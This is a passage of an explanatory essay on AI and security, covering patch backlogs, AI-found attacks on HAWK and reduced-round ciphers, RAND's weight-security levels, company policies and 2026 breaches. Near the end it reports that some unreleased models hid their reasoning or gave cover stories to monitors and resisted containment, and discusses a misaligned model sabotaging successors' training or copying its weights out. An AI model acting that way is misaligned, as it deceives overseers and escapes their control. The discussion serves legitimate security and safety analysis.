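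Finding flaws faster can make an organisation less safe if it is slow to install patches. Suppose it receives 50 relevant patches a month and takes two months on average to install each one. At any time, it has about 100 known flaws unpatched. If AI increases this to 500 patches a month and the delay stays the same, it has about 1,000. Attackers can also compare the patched code with the old code to see where each flaw was. The increase need not be permanent, because old code contains a limited number of flaws, but it could last for years. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month of 2026.

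According to Martin, the NCSC nevertheless predicted in that year's annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. The agency added that this advantage "is not a given". Its prediction and Chismon's warning could both be right if attackers benefit first and defenders later.

Such a reversal is arithmetically possible. In the 1,000-flaw example, suppose AI raises the defenders' chance of finding and fixing each flaw from 99% to 99.99%, and the attacker's chance of finding it from 10% to 50%. The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw that the defenders missed then falls from about 63% to about 5%, even though the attacker has also improved. If both sides use the same model, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first. All this assumes that people install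 the patches.

Formal verification could remove whole classes of flaws before anyone has to search for them. It has remained rare because it takes so much work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. AI reduces that work, as it did for the signature program *libshrincs*. But that program is small, while Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, many with no written specification to verify them against. Cryptographer Matthew Green adds on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that a human expert often still has to check how the theorem is stated.

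### The exception for cryptography

Dai exempted cryptography from his pessimism because a longer key adds little work for the defender and a great deal for the attacker. In July 2026, AI tested that exemption on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the area, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

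HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not established whether that was possible for HAWK. One copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second copy made it work. The attack used known techniques, which Green found particularly concerning because it suggests that other schemes may also be vulnerable to more thorough use of them.

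The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. For example, if a scheme's strength falls from 128 bits to 64, the work falls from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The imagined machine that needs eleven trillion years to try every 128-bit key would finish in 18 seconds. The drop for the smallest version of HAWK was smaller, with the expected work falling from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

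Doubling HAWK's key size would restore the lost strength, so even after a severe break, the defender's remedy is modest by the standards of ordinary software. But larger keys would remove the efficiency that was HAWK's selling point. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July. Nobody had deployed it, and human cryptographers had broken new candidate schemes before, including SIKE, which was broken in an hour on a laptop.

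The threat to established symmetric ciphers is much smaller. Mythos Preview also made an attack on AES 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack only works against a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The attacker would first have to get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of the attacker's choosing. The model can also recover the key of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, but only if the cipher runs 13 of its 24 rounds. The full versions of both ciphers remain unbroken, and designers can add rounds with little extra computation.

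Green explains that designers can make symmetric ciphers as messy as they like, but a public-key scheme needs a problem with enough mathematical structure to give the key's owner a secret shortcut, and an attacker may be able to exploit the same structure. People have found only a handful of suitable problems. Green thinks too few researchers have studied even the older ones, such as the problem behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks remain to be found.

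AI has also found an error in the kind of proof that Dai distrusted. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that models found a mistake in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme. Such discoveries are slow to verify when nobody can check them by running the attack. The model took a week to produce the AES result, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

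Dai's exemption therefore holds for mature symmetric ciphers but looks less reliable for public-key schemes, especially new ones. That matters because strangers on the internet rely on public-key cryptography to agree on the keys for their symmetric ciphers.

### Building defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to deliberately shift the balance toward defence. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster without giving central authorities more power. His programme covers disease, physical attack and misinformation as well as computer security. It is nearly the opposite of Dai's Friendly AI, which would provide security by taking control first.

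Dai's 2025 list of AI problems that he thought too few people understood included the likelihood that offence will dominate, which would make defensive acceleration less valuable.

The Course Correct, a blog, argues that there is no single offence-defence balance, because the ratio of costs depends on who is attacking, what they want and what they face. A defence can also make another kind of attack more attractive. In one of the blog's examples, a country builds impenetrable border walls, and a neighbour with biological weapons becomes more willing to use them because the walls would keep the disease from spreading back.

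The evidence from computing fits this view better than it fits any general verdict. Buterin can point to PHP, where people using AI repaired shared software in time, and to a government now testing its own networks with AI. Dai can point to organisations that install patches late and to the models that got through Zero Energy. Dai's prediction also covers biology and persuasion, where success at fixing software is weak evidence of who would win.

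Buterin sees time as the greater difficulty. The criticism of his programme that he found most compelling was that defence might win given fifty years, but superhuman AI might be only about six years away. His first answer is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their equipment, which would address the weak incentives that Whitehouse described. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

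Dai also wants a pause, but he and Buterin disagree about how much a short one would achieve. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Dai suspects short pauses would achieve surprisingly little compared with long ones, because AI could go wrong in many separate ways and solving a few of the problems would leave the rest.

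## Protecting model weights and the case for security work

Dai and Buterin were arguing about how to defend a whole society. Since about 2019, people worried about AI have also gone into security work for a narrower purpose, to stop thieves from copying model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

Copying a model's weights is far cheaper than producing them, so a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words.

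A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither with a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. The model's trained refusals offer little protection either, because they are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with some further training.

Dai's argument about defining "secure" applies only weakly to model weights, because whether a file has left a company's computers doesn't depend on a theory of human goals. His economic argument still applies, because a thief needs only one way in, and RAND warns that extra spending against hackers does not make up for a gap in physical security. But a company defending a single file has some advantages. It decides who may read the file, and frontier models, which already took up terabytes in 2024, are harder to smuggle out than a password or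 a page of source code.

### The shortage of people

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early case for this work in a post about security careers. They expected leading AI projects to attract increasingly sophisticated attacks, including from states. Theft could let a malicious or careless group deploy a very powerful AI first. It could also intensify a race between developers and leave less time for alignment research.

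Zabel and Muehlhauser's evidence of a shortage came from their own attempts to recruit. Open Philanthropy had begun looking for a full-time security specialist in February 2018 and had not yet hired one. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, often running large teams, and an unusual job at a foundation would do less for their careers. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated current demand for specialists focused on catastrophic risks at roughly 3 to 15 people. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would exceed 75.

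With numbers that small, one more capable person could make a difference. But the numbers are guesses by two people who were trying to hire, and a few dozen vacancies can't justify sending a large share of a field into security. The two also expected the training to be very hard and did not know how many people would succeed. In April 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made information security one of its priority paths, and its announcement, *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023), directed readers to the pair's post.

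Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who studied AI governance, argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that ordinary corporate security would not be enough. They pointed out that a modern model depends on many people and machines. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need for access, and their work relied on cloud services, data pipelines and outside suppliers. Teenagers had probably carried out the 2020 takeover of prominent Twitter accounts, and early signs suggested that teenagers had also hacked the chipmaker Nvidia; a state could do much more. Ladish and Heim called for an "extraordinary" effort, starting at once because security is hard to add later.

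One commenter doubted that any effort by AI companies could keep out the best-funded states, which can recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier's product. The commenter thought companies could stop most other attackers, but that stopping those states would require treaties. Ladish replied that nobody had tested this, and that it was worth testing because many plans for safe AI fail if security is impossible. The commenter also noted that espionage sometimes reduces risk, since a government that learns its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners.

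On LessWrong, another commenter objected that very little research on AI capabilities spreads through espionage. The objection was fair for methods, which companies were still publishing in detail, but it is weaker for the weights of the leading commercial models, which their owners don't publish.

### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers identified 38 ways to steal model weights, drawing on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The methods fall into nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38 methods against real targets. One method requires only a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a device.

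The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each method was to work for each of five classes of attacker against a technology company with ordinary defences. The scores summarise their opinions rather than measured success rates. The experts judged eight of the methods probably infeasible for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

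| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying |
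| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights protected even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware |

RAND wants two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, even staff with approved access should be unable to carry much data out of the room, and engineers must not connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault. The company would also have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source.

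In 2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies and that some of the work could take years. A model that serves customers is the hardest to secure because it has to stay connected to the outside world.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, the expensive levels would mostly protect against attackers whom the cheaper ones already stop.

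### What the companies have promised

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The security measures were aimed at non-state attackers and included limits on outgoing data, control over which programs can run on employees' computers, and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive access. About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats.

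The limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. A thief who can send out a billion bits per second needs about four and a half hours to steal a two-terabyte model. If the company limits suspicious connections to a million bits per second, the theft takes 185 days, and the company has that long to notice it. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic says it expects to eventually make such theft very difficult even for an attacker who has otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems.

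RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it would fail and obstruct legitimate work. One difficulty is that a popular service that sends its users a million words per second, at six bytes per word, sends two terabytes in about four days. A thief who could hide the weights in that traffic would not need a faster connection.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry, while Anthropic's own firm plan is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also promises "moonshot"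 research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, which it had begun by April. In addition, it promises to keep full logs of critical development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble.

The argument about competitors applies more to pausing AI development than to protecting weights, because a developer that protects its weights makes them harder to steal whatever its rivals do. But if a rival has a similar model and weaker security, a state will steal the rival's model instead, so some of the benefit depends on every developer's security.

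Google DeepMind tied its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could greatly help people build weapons of mass destruction and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI used its own categories in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. It required a "High" standard of security for models with "High" capability, and promised to halt development of models with "Critical" capability until it had defined adequate safeguards. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told her it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

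Outsiders know little about which level any company has reached. After leaving Anthropic, Ladish gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, though he thought the problem was solvable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the framework to the methods behind the models, says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the kind of measures required at the lower levels. Neither the talk nor the report is an audit, and companies have a good reason to keep the details private, since a published list of gaps would help thieves.

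### Two breaches in October 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers nine days later. Prosecutors accuse him of planting the device to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

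Later that month a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours. Cathedral says it followed the rules of Anthropic's programme that allows outsiders to test its defences. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through ordinary sales, personnel and IT software from other companies. Cathedral says they found salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms a limited intrusion but says nobody reached the weights, source code or customer conversations. It says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accuses Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security.

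Neither case shows that the protection of weights failed, although the assurances come from the companies themselves. Both cases involved methods, which are harder to protect. According to RAND's 2026 study, a developer's methods are spread across code, messages and people's heads, and a listener can pick some of them up from one brief conversation. A thief who learns a method still has to pay for training, so losing a method is a smaller loss than losing the weights. But as companies protect the weights better, spies have more reason to target the methods.

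### How much a lock can achieve

Open-weight models limit the value of protecting other models' weights. A commenter raised an early version of this objection with Ladish and Heim, noting that open copies of OpenAI's systems had followed quickly. Ladish answered that companies were becoming more cautious about publishing. Open models have still kept coming, only months behind the best models. If the gap is eight months, perfect security keeps a given ability out of general circulation for about eight months, which can be long enough to patch important software. A thief who can steal every new model gets its abilities without that delay.

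Outsiders can also imitate a model without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. RAND counts this technique, called distillation, among its 38 methods. Defences include limits on how much one account can ask and automatic checks for suspicious questions. The imitator still has to pay for computing power and may end up with a weaker model. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how well the attacks or the defences would work.

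Some critics worry more about what would happen if security work succeeded. A commenter asked Ladish and Heim whether totalitarian governments could use the same security methods. Ladish replied that he was not very worried about people learning to hack, because that field was already large, but he did not address whether better security could protect a tyranny. Secrecy could also give great power to a few companies. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. Mills reports that some in the industry favour keeping the strongest models inside the leading companies and selling only particular uses of them. She also reports that employees fear their executives will put profit before safety.

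For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends restricting insiders as well, with controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. This is the right kind of answer, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry, and for now each company would have to enforce the controls on its own chief executive.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model may be dangerous even if its weights are never stolen. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. Mills also attributes the hack of Hugging Face,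 a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

Much like Dai's robot servant, a misaligned model working inside an AI company already has permission to use its owner's keys, so locks don't keep it out. In its policy, Anthropic considers the possibility that such a model could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe, and the model could do both without moving any files.

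Weight security makes it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. The model would have to move the same terabytes as a human thief, so a limit on outgoing data would slow both. Using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems would also help, if the AI doing the searching is trustworthy.

### Security or alignment

Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe from a developer's own misaligned model and an independent 5% risk from a stolen one. The chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so the total risk is 14.5%.

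If alignment research halves the misalignment risk, the total risk falls by 4.75 percentage points, to 9.75%. If security work halves the theft risk, the total falls by 2.25 points, to 12.25%. Security work therefore reduces the total risk more per dollar if halving the theft risk costs less than about 47% as much as halving the misalignment risk.

The answer changes if the risks are linked. Suppose that thieves run the model without changing it, and that better alignment would also halve the danger from stolen copies. Alignment work then saves 7.125 points, and security work has to cost less than about 32% as much to be the better choice.

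But thieves can remove the alignment training. Better alignment then doesn't make the stolen copies safer, and they may be more dangerous than the original. If this doubles the risk from theft to 10%, the total risk becomes 19%, and halving either risk lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points. Security is then the better investment whenever it costs less. Duettmann argues in *Part 1 Direct help with AI info and computer security* that AI safety in practice requires a system that is both aligned and hard to steal.

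Zabel and Muehlhauser's worry about races suggests that security could also reduce misalignment risk. Suppose that halving the theft risk in the original example also eases the race enough to cut the misalignment risk from 10% to 9%. Security then lowers the total risk by about 3.2 percentage points, and it is worth funding at up to 68% of the cost of alignment.

The invented numbers leave out how hard it is to halve each risk. RAND says the cost of security rises steeply with each level. Known measures could plausibly halve the theft risk if most of it comes from criminals and careless employees, but halving it may require SL4 or SL5 if the main threat is a determined state. There are no comparable estimates for alignment, and Mills's sources say researchers have not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. Someone equally good at both kinds of work would therefore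 have to guess how hard it is to halve the alignment risk. The choice is easier for a security engineer with no talent for alignment research, and Zabel and Muehlhauser were mainly trying to recruit people with technical skills of that kind.
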